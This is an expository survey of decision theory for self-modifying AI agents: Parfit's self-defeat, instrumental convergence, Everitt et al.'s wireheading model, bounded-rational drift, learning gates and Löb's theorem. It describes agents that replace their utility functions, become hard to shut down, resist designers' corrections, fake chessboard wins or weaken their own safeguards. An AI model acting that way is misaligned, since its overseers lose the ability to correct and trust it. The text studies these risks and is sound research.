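# Rational choice by agents that can rewrite themselves, and when it defeats their own goals

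## Self-modifying agents and what it means for a way of choosing to defeat itself

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own goals, beliefs or decision procedure, or when it builds a new agent to act in its place. The resulting agent, whether rewritten or new, is its successor. People modify themselves a little when they train a habit, or when they decide to have a child, knowing that parenthood will change what they care about. A computer program with access to its own code could change itself far more, and much of the recent literature is about such programs.

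An agent's current goals can give it good reason to modify itself. But when several agents each modify themselves for such a reason, they can all end up worse off by their original goals, meaning those they had before any self-modification. If none of them miscalculated, the fault may lie in the theory of rational choice they followed. Judging whether it does requires some terms from decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, and from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose.

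### Choosing alone and choosing among others

An agent that is unsure what its acts will bring about can still compare them by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of an act with a 9/10 chance of bringing a benefit B and a 1/10 chance of losing something worth twice as much. Its expected utility is 9/10 × B − 1/10 × 2B, or 0.7B.

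Two theories differ over which probabilities belong in that sum. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that has the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence. The theories agree on most everyday choices but can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, such as the choice a near-copy of the agent is making in another room.

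The prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory, shows the difference. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by informing. With utilities in place of prison terms, and A's number first in each cell, the outcomes are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

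If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is better for a player whatever the others do, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, because a player that switched alone would fall from 1 to 0. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2.

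An agent that follows CDT defects. Let p be the probability that B cooperates. A's choice has no effect on B's, so p is the same whatever A does. A expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from defecting and 2p from cooperating, so defecting is better by 1 for any p. An agent that follows EDT may cooperate. If A thinks that B's choice will match its own with probability q, then A expects 2q if it cooperates and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q if it defects, so it cooperates when q exceeds 3/4. The EDT agent also defects against a stranger whose choice has no connection with its own.

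The dominance reasoning works only if neither player's choice affects the other's. According to Parfit, this condition holds only when each player must make a final choice before learning what the other chose, and that is rare in practice. He discusses the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which secret research on new weapons may meet this condition. Production and deployment are more doubtful cases because each side can watch the other and the decisions recur, so one side's restraint now may lead the other to show restraint later.

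### Why an agent would change itself

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach other goals. Self-improvement is a natural candidate. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that goal-seeking AI systems of any design will tend to model and improve themselves, protect their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro's reason for self-improvement is that its benefits last. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, explained that a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything the system does from then on.

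The same permanence makes a mistake more harmful. A change that subtly alters the system's goals also shapes all its later behaviour, which may be very bad by the goals it has today. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that takes on the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion, and so works against what it originally wanted. He therefore expects agents to improve their abilities eagerly and to guard their goals.

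The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes cognitive enhancement and what he calls goal-content integrity, the preservation of one's present final goals. (Subgoals are another matter; a sensible agent revises those all the time.)

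Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about how far agents will enhance themselves. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove every irrationality that doesn't take too many resources to remove, because others could exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up its resources travelling in circles. Bostrom argues that an agent which doesn't expect to meet an exploiter loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and that thinking takes time and storage. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He thinks the incentive to self-enhance is very strong in one special case, where an agent has nearly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. One way to reach that position is recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a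 better successor.

The reasoning so far favours gaining new abilities but keeping old goals. An agent normally serves its present goals best by keeping them, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a version of this for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their current utility function. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Two minor ones are that a goal may take up more storage than it is worth, and that an agent may have goals about its own goals. The important exception arises because other agents respond to the goals an agent has. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that adds to its utility function a desire for retribution, even to its own detriment, and deters a potential attacker by revealing the new function. In Bostrom's version, an agent misses beneficial deals because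 nobody can trust it to keep its side, so it adopts honouring its agreements as a final goal and lets others verify the change. Such a change is a commitment if it binds the agent's later choices and the agent cannot undo it.

An agent can sometimes serve its original goals best by changing them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, ask why an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do this instead of keeping its goals and behaving in whatever way serves them best. They answer that others can see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly. They expect most cases of deliberate goal change to meet three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else does not have this reason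 to change its goals.

### Parfit's kinds of self-defeat

Parfit asks of a theory about what to do whether people who follow it achieve the aims it gives them. For a theory T he calls these the T-given aims. Under the self-interest theory, for example, each person has the aim that his own life go as well as possible for him. Someone *successfully follows* T when he does the act that, of those open to him, best achieves his T-given aims. There are then four ways for T to be self-defeating:

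- *Directly individually*: it is certain that a person who successfully follows T will thereby achieve his own T-given aims worse than if he had not successfully followed it.
- *Directly collectively*: it is certain that if all members of a group successfully follow T, they will thereby leave the T-given aims of each worse achieved than if none of them had.
- *Indirectly individually*: a person who tries to achieve his T-given aims will, on the whole, achieve them worse.
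- *Indirectly collectively*: the members of a group will achieve their T-given aims worse if they all try to achieve them, or all have the disposition to.

*Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989), a critical notice of Parfit's book, distinguishes direct self-defeat, which comes from actually doing what a theory T recommends, from indirect self-defeat, which comes from trying to do it or from having the desire or disposition to do it.

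The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case of direct collective self-defeat. Two players who both successfully follow the self-interest theory make no mistake, but each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each have got if neither had followed it.

Parfit illustrates indirect individual self-defeat with a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver around, a stranger, a large reward for a lift, to be paid once he is home. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. He knows this and cannot lie convincingly, so the stranger can tell and does not give him a lift. Parfit argues that he cannot solve the problem by deciding now to keep the promise, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Each of his acts may be the best available to him, yet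 he spends the night in the desert because of the kind of person he is. He would have got home if he were disposed to keep promises even when doing so was worse for him. Parfit sets aside cases in which people pursue their own interest incompetently, such as a thief who keeps misjudging when he will get away with it.

A theory can be directly self-defeating for a single agent only if the agent's aims change over time. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, uses a version of Parfit's Russian nobleman, who at 20 is a fervent left-winger and knows that by 60 he will be an equally fervent right-winger. At 20 he can bind himself to give $50,000 to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. Suppose that at each age he should satisfy the preferences he has then. He makes both gifts and they cancel out, but at both ages he would have preferred to make neither,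 so he is in a prisoner's dilemma with himself. Parfit points out that the self-interest theory cannot fail in this way, because it gives a person the same aim at all times. An agent that rewrites its goals can fail in this way, because its aims change.

Parfit's example of indirect collective self-defeat is consequentialism, the view that the one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. He thinks outcomes would probably be worse if everybody were a pure do-gooder than if people also had some other dispositions, such as a refusal to kill even when they believe killing would make the outcome better.

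The word "certain" in the definitions of direct self-defeat excludes a type of case that will matter wherever a game has more than one equilibrium. Parfit first considers a definition without the word, but rejects it because of coordination problems. Suppose two people share the aim of bringing about the best outcome, and each chooses among three acts. If both do act 1, the outcome is third-best. If both do act 2, it is second-best. If one does act 2 and the other does act 3, it is the best possible. Every other combination is bad. Two people who both do act 1 have each successfully followed their theory, since either would make the outcome worse by switching alone. Two people who both do act 2 have not, since either could improve the outcome by switching to act 3, yet they do better than the pair who both do act 1. But the best combinations also count as successfully following the theory,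 so following it allows the best outcome without guaranteeing it. Fullhart calls such a theory "possibly directly self-defeating", a broader class that also includes cases where the loss is certain.

### The argument in six steps

With these terms in place, the argument about self-modifying agents runs as follows. Each step has an assumption attached.

1. Agents choose means to their goals. This assumes goals settled enough for an agent to compare its options by them.
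2. Changing oneself is such a means, partly because others react to what one is. For that part, others must be able to observe the change, at least roughly.
3. Each agent gains by changing itself, whatever the others do. This assumes that one agent's change does not influence whether the others change.
4. When all of them change, each does worse by its original goals than if none had. This assumes that the changes hurt the other agents by more than they help the agent that makes them.
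5. Further rounds of self-modification repeat the loss or deepen it. This assumes that nothing which happens between rounds gives the agents a way out.
6. So the theory that recommended each change is self-defeating, and perhaps mistaken. The word "mistaken" needs the further assumption that a theory of individual choice is answerable for what happens when everyone follows it, which Parfit denied in the case of the self-interest theory.

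The payoff table above fits steps 3 and 4 if "cooperate" means keeping one's goals, "defect" means changing them, and the numbers measure success by the original goals. Each agent gains 1 by changing, whatever the other does, but if both change, each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got had both kept their goals. Changing goals produces no payoff until the changed agents act, so the payoffs must come from a later stage of play, which the table doesn't show. A game in which agents first choose their goals or dispositions and then act on them is a modification game.

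Step 5 can happen in two ways. In the simpler one, the same dilemma returns with lower payoffs. If every payoff in the table drops by 1, mutual restraint now gives each agent the 1 it already has. Each agent still gains 1 by changing again, whatever the other does, so both change and fall to 0.

The other way occurs only in agents that rewrite their goals. The successor makes the next choice by its new goals, which may give less weight to what the original agent wanted. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that seal an alliance by each adopting a goal that gives half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Each expects more of its favourite object as a result. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its goals. Suppose that war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks,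 while surrender would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. At half weight each, war is worth 40 and surrender 50, so both allies surrender. By the paperclip maximiser's original goal, war was worth 40 and surrender 0. It had good reason to agree to each change by the goals it held at the time, but the two changes together left it with a goal opposed to paperclips.

The argument involves two of Parfit's kinds of self-defeat. An agent in the desert driver's position loses because of its disposition, which is indirect individual self-defeat, and this gives it a motive to become a different kind of agent. But changing oneself is also an act. If every agent succeeds in changing itself and every agent loses as a result, the theory behind the choice is directly collectively self-defeating, which is the claim in step 6.

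No single paper appears to state all six steps, so the version here combines separate literatures. The first two steps come from work on the instrumental goals of AI systems, the middle ones from game theory, and the conclusion from Parfit and the debate that followed him. Miller and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. They describe a "hyper-competitive" environment in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the agents do not coordinate to limit the competition. Each agent gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to influencing other agents, and the remaining 1 − p to everything else it cares about. If resources rise with p and many agents are struggling to survive, p approaches one and the original goals lose almost all their weight. Agents able to make a binding agreement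 might cap p well below one and keep much of the weight on their original goals.

Their bargaining example has a different structure. Two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly gives itself an enormous disutility from receiving less than $80 can probably secure that amount, but two such agents get nothing. The change helps an agent only against one that hasn't made it, so both agents can lose without step 3 holding in full. Miller and colleagues don't address step 6. They note that the choice between causal, evidential and other decision theories probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they decline to pursue it.

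## Would a single agent rewrite itself, and would it lose by doing so?

A single agent with no rivals to impress or deter is the simplest test of the argument. If such an agent would defeat its original goals by rewriting itself, something other than competition causes the damage. But an agent that would keep its goals whenever it had the choice could only get a motive for changing them from outside itself.

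### An agent that picks its own successor

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter modeled this choice in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each time step, the agent acts and the world returns an observation. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its action, given everything that has happened so far. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing the one it already has.

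The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A score n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A perfect score at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Let u be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy. Let u′ and π′ be the ones its successor will have if the agent takes a given action. Let V be the value of everything after the current step, worked out by the same method. The agent can then value the action in three ways:

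- *Hedonistic*: the expected value of u′ + γV. Whichever utility function the agent has by then scores each later step.
- *Ignorant*: the expected value of u + γV. The present function u scores every later step, and the agent assumes that π will go on choosing its actions.
- *Realistic*: the expected value of u + γV. The present function u again scores every later step, but the agent knows that π′ will be choosing.

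Suppose γ is 0.9, so no future can be worth more than 10. An agent gets 0.6 per step under its current utility function, and it can switch to one that always returns 1. The switch takes effect at the next step. The successor then has nothing to gain from working, so it gets 0 per step under the old function.

| | Value of keeping u | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
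| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Refuses |

Keeping u is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents. The hedonistic agent values switching at 10, because it counts a reading of 1 at every step afterwards. The ignorant agent expects to keep getting 0.6 a step after a switch, because it assumes its successor will still follow its present policy. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the step in which it switches and nothing afterwards.

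A switch cuts utility from 6 to 0.6, as measured by the original utility function, whichever agent makes it. But neither agent that might switch is a clear case of a theory defeating itself. The hedonistic agent gets the high reading it was after. The ignorant agent loses because it has a false belief about who will make its choices, and Parfit set aside losses that come from incompetence.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a chess program that sends its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program submits the command and no longer tries to win at chess. In the worst case, it then acts only to keep itself running so that it continues to receive the 1, and becomes hard to shut down. A realistic program can find the same bug without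 using it, because a successor that scores 1 for any move would win fewer games.

The protection covers only the utility function. A realistic program might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened, because this changes the function's inputs but not the function.

### What foresight protects, and what it assumes

The main theorem about realistic agents is that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic valuation, every later policy also acts optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the current policy acts optimally but picks a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so this choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the initial policy. An optimal policy would not make that choice, so the successor must also act optimally.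 The same reasoning applies to each later successor.

The agent may still rewrite itself, for example into code that makes the same choices, or into a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach. But it won't make any change that leaves it worse off by its original goals.

An agent that already makes the best choice in every situation can't gain anything by rewriting itself, because a successor could match it but not beat it. Omohundro gives a motive for self-improvement that applies to agents with limited computing power, which is that better algorithms make everything else go better. The model leaves out such limits.

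The theorem also assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. The utility function assigns no reward or penalty to self-modification itself, and the agent's beliefs about what it will observe depend on what it does in the world, not on how it has rewritten itself. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, but it is crucial to the argument about several agents because it fails when other agents can see a modification and respond to it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the strategic goal changes that Miller and colleagues describe.

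Another assumption is that the agent can combine any act in the world with any change to itself, including no change. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case where it can't. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Whichever button it presses, its only goal becomes pressing the other one. The agent can therefore keep its original goal only by pressing right every time, which does nothing to achieve that goal. It does better by its original goal if it presses left, even though it then loses that goal.

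An agent can also have reason to change how it decides while keeping its goals. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a predictor that is never wrong. The predictor analysed the agent's program yesterday and gave the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would hand over one paperclip at the second of two stages. At the first stage, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

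Suppose the agent follows EDT. If it hears the prediction, it will refuse to hand over a paperclip because doing so would only lose it one, and it expects that the predictor foresaw this and gave it nothing. If it stays ignorant, handing over the paperclip will be good evidence that it has the 100. So it gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more and ends with 9. With the same goal, it would have expected to end with 99 if it had been able to bind itself at the start to hand over the single paperclip whatever it heard. The realistic theorem doesn't cover this case either, because in that model the world responds to what an agent does and has no access to its program.

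Goal preservation creates problems for the agent's designers. If they got the initial utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop itself from exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

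*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, applies the realistic idea to reward hacking, in which a learning system exploits a flaw in its reward signal and scores highly while failing at the intended task. Their method treats each new piece of experience as a possible modification of the agent. It forecasts how training would go with and without that experience, so that the agent can judge the change by its current utility.

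### Small errors in choosing a successor

The theorem assumes the agent never makes a suboptimal choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but allows four kinds of imperfection, each limited in size. It measures how much value an agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there, without discounting the loss back to the start.

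| Imperfection | Bound on the loss from step t on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best total value by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but never more than 1/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 0.82 at step 21, all 10 from step 45 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01: 0.2 at any step |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01: 1.65 at any step |
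| It discounts the future too steeply | Roughly (2γ\*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ\*), where γ\* is the correct factor and k is the number of steps over which the agent's own discounting halves a score | γ = 0.9, γ\* = 0.99: about 87 out of a possible 100, at any step |

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time. The bound on that loss doubles about every seven steps at γ = 0.9 and about every 69 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs still chooses perfectly according to them, so the theorem applies to it too. Its successors inherit the errors and act on them no worse than it did. Such errors can still cause large losses, such as the impatient agent's 87 out of 100, but the agent doesn't add to those losses by rewriting itself.

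A construction from the proof explains the growth. An agent can earn 1 at every step by working. It works for one step and then switches to a slightly different policy, which does the same, until after 44 steps the current policy does nothing forever. With γ at 0.9, this idleness reduces the plan's value at the first step by 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 can accept the plan. By step 45, though, its successor is losing all of the 10 that it could still have earned.

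If the agent's original goals include the discounting, it has lost at most 0.1 by those goals, and Tětek and colleagues say that someone who cares only about discounted utility needn't worry. The result matters if the designers or the agent cared about step 45 as much as step 1 and the discount factor was only a convenience, perhaps because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think this case is more likely.

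These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model has no human operators who could correct the agent, and the agent does not reason explicitly about its own fallibility. Their comparison also favors agents that can't modify themselves, because it assumes that those agents err by at most ε in every situation they reach. A fixed policy of working for 44 steps and then stopping would look just as good at step 1 but do just as badly at step 45. The ability to self-modify makes a difference when the designers have checked the original policy in later situations but nobody has checked its successors.

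### Changes that pay now and undermine learning

An agent can also damage its ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that tests prediction rules against examples and picks one. The rules it can choose from form its hypothesis class. The capacity of a class is measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains a rule to match every possible labelling.

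Suppose the agent labels points on a line as plus or minus using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so the class of these rules has capacity d + 1. With 20 examples, an agent that has raised its degree to 19 can fit the labels perfectly even if they are random. The perfect fit is then no evidence that it will label the next point correctly. Yet each increase in degree may have raised the agent's utility by improving the fit to the examples it had.

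Wang and colleagues call this mismatch the utility-learning tension. Their agent makes a change exactly when it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. They ask when such an agent can still learn in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense. Given enough examples, a PAC learner very probably comes close to the best rule in its class, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the process that generates them.

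Their answer is that the agent keeps the PAC guarantee if and only if the union of all the classes it could reach by its own rule for accepting changes has finite capacity. Limiting each class separately is not enough. Polynomials of any one degree have finite capacity, but if the agent can keep raising the degree, the union has infinite capacity, and no number of examples is sufficient for every case.

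Proving that an agent will destroy its guarantee requires stronger assumptions. The agent must always have an available change that increases capacity without worsening the fit, and its utility must include a bonus for capacity itself. Such an agent adds capacity at every step. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without the bonus can also destroy its guarantee if nothing caps its capacity, but they don't prove that it must.

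An agent that loses the guarantee may also still perform well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often predict well despite having far more capacity than worst-case theory would allow. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't measure how much performance an agent loses in practice.

The tension also depends on the agent being short-sighted. A realistic agent that wanted accurate predictions next year would weigh a change's improvement to its fit today against the harm to its later learning. But it could do so only if it could foresee the harm, and its immediate evidence, a better fit, would favor the change.

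Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates to keep a self-modifying learner safe. The agent accepts a change only if both conditions hold:

- The error on separate validation data falls by at least 2e + τ, where e is the most by which validation error can plausibly differ from true error and τ is a chosen margin.
- The new hypothesis class stays inside a fixed family of limited capacity, which the designers chose before looking at the validation data.

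Suppose e is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so a change must lower the validation error by at least 0.05. If the validation error falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the old rule's true error was at least 0.28 and the new rule's is at most 0.27, so the true error has fallen by at least τ. The capacity limit makes a single value of e valid for every rule the agent might try. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the family has a true error of 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

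The gates are part of the agent, and an agent that wants higher utility now may have reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates impossible to alter, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every change to them to preserve the same capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the safeguards themselves. A harder version of this problem arises when an agent must prove that a successor is trustworthy.

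*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to safety training. It treats human feedback, written constitutions and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as signals for learning or control. If an agent's changes to itself expand its capacity without limit, a finite amount of correction may stop generalising to new situations. The designers would then be unable to fix a goal they had got wrong, even if the agent had never tried to resist them.

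### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

The realistic theorem concerns agents that value the future in one particular way. Gallow asks more broadly whether we should expect an agent to keep its desires if we know almost nothing about what it wants. He supposes that we draw the agent's desires at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and that how strongly it wants one outcome is independent of how strongly it wants another.

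In his simplest case, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about the prize, it never has a reason to change its desires. With half of the possible desires, the agent prefers b, so it keeps them so that it can choose b. With the other half, it prefers a and gets a whether or not it changes.

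The result is weaker once the agent may also care whether its desires change. There are then three outcomes: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. The agent changes its desires only if the third is best. Gallow concludes that it is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the strength of its desire for each outcome comes from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that it keeps its desires is 2/3.

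This bias is limited. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but he doesn't estimate how often real decisions have this form, and the two-button case goes the other way. When there are many options, one can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Gallow also grants his opponents the assumption that desires are random, though he thinks it's fair to worry that an AI system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

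Gallow finds no similar bias towards self-improvement and, if anything, a slight bias against it. An agent that makes itself smarter may not know what it will choose afterwards, so the act could lead to many different outcomes. Such an act tends to have a middling expected utility, because good and bad outcomes average out, so it is less often the best choice than an act with a predictable result. Self-improvement may still often be worthwhile, but the case for it depends on the agent's particular goals and circumstances.

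*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) makes a more basic objection to goal preservation. It argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure of means-end rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the ends it has. Suppose an agent has the goal of making paperclips and gives it up at noon. Before noon, it does what the goal requires. After noon, it makes no paperclips, but it no longer has the goal, so it never fails to take a necessary means to an end it has at the time.

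One reply is that giving up a goal can itself be an act, which the agent performs while it still has the goal. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses using its present utility function, and the new one takes over at the next step. The realistic agent in the worked example still has its present goal when it compares 6 with 0.6, so switching would mean choosing the option that serves that goal worse.

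A defender of the timing argument could answer that goals often lapse without anyone choosing to drop them. A person may stop wanting to be a pianist, and then there is no act of abandonment to criticise. But an agent might foresee at eleven that its goal will lapse at noon, and be able to prevent this easily. If its goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, including those it could make in the afternoon, then preventing the lapse serves the goal it has at eleven, and it fails by its own standards if it does nothing.

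The timing argument is stronger against the claim that means-end rationality preserves goals by itself. The hedonistic agent is a counterexample, since it drops its original utility function by taking the best means to its end. An agent whose goal concerns only the present has no reason to preserve that goal, and one that can't foresee a change can't be at fault for failing to prevent it. The case for goal preservation applies only to an agent that cares about the future state of the world, foresees what its successor would do and can choose whether to make the change.

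The agents in the six-step argument meet these conditions because they change themselves on purpose and judge each change by the goals they are about to give up.

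## Can the agent trust what it turns into?

The realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' model can foresee what a successor will do because they know its policy. But the usual reason to build a successor is to get something more capable, and an agent can't work out in advance everything a more capable agent will choose.

### Reasoning about a smarter agent

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a research plan by Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a parent agent can't check what a smarter successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know every action the successor would take, so the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents.

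A parent can still know much about where its successor's actions will lead. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its chess moves, but they knew it would try to win. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* puts it, they could predict the consequences of the moves better than the moves themselves. They were confident because they understood how the program searched through possible games.

Fallenstein and Soares (2015) use the term "Vingean reflection" for an agent's reasoning about its own future versions, which may be far more intelligent than it is. The agent has to make general claims, such as "any action my successor takes will be safe", without checking each action. The usual expected-utility calculation models this poorly because it assumes the agent already knows what follows from each of its options, including everything a successor would do.

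Fallenstein and Soares review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Engineers already use formal logic where failure is very costly, as in autopilot software, and an agent might want similar assurance before it hands over control. In their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they say that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares use proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

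### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Suppose T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, which lets it express statements about its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ if T proves the statement φ, and write □φ for the statement, inside T, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ. This is surprising because anyone who relies on T presumably believes the quoted sentence for every φ.

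The proof uses three facts about T. First, if T proves a sentence, then T also proves that the sentence is provable in T. Second, T can prove the first fact. Third, T can prove that if it proves both φ → χ and φ, then it proves χ. Now suppose that T ⊢ (□φ → φ).

1. A standard technique for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. From a proof of ψ, T could get a proof of □ψ → φ and also a proof of □ψ. Together they give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
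3. Combining this with the supposition gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
5. It follows that T ⊢ □ψ and, by step 3, that T ⊢ φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1) then means that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

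Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described what this means for self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). For example, an agent that runs a dam might have the goal G that the reservoir never overflows. It takes an action b only if it can prove in system T that b → G, meaning that if b happens, the reservoir never overflows. It is considering a successor that plans better but follows the same rule and uses the same T.

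1. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G.
2. To approve the successor, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will in fact achieve G. It therefore has to get from "T proves b → G" to "b → G".
3. By Löb's theorem, T allows that inference only if T already proves b → G. The parent would have to prove for itself that each action is safe.
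4. A smarter successor may take actions the parent has never thought of, so the parent cannot check them one by one. It does not approve the successor.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent would have the same trouble with an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle does not depend on any suspicious feature of the successor.

The parent cannot establish that its successor is sound by reasoning that its own methods are sound and that the successor uses the same methods. This reasoning requires the parent to trust its own proofs. But if the designers add "whatever this system proves is true" to the system's own axioms, the system becomes inconsistent by Löb's theorem. It can then prove anything, including that it is safe to leave the gates shut in a flood.

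A parent can safely trust a weaker system. Call the original system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because the inference in step 2 is now an axiom, but it can't approve one that reasons in T₁. If the designers build T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way and start the agent at T₁₀, it can have ten generations of successors, each reasoning in a weaker system than its parent does. The last one uses T₀ and can't approve even a copy of itself. Each generation may be faster and better at planning, but it will accept fewer proofs.

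### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to start the agent at a high level, such as one billion, so that it can rewrite itself a billion times. That many rewrites may be enough in practice, but this fix doesn't explain why an agent should trust a successor at its own level, and the agent has to treat its remaining levels as a resource that runs out.

Another repair would let the agent approve any successor that keeps the same safety check, without proving that actions which pass the check achieve G. This avoids the inference that Löb's theorem blocks. But then no successor can improve the check or the logic behind it, and the agent must trust that its designers made the check sound.

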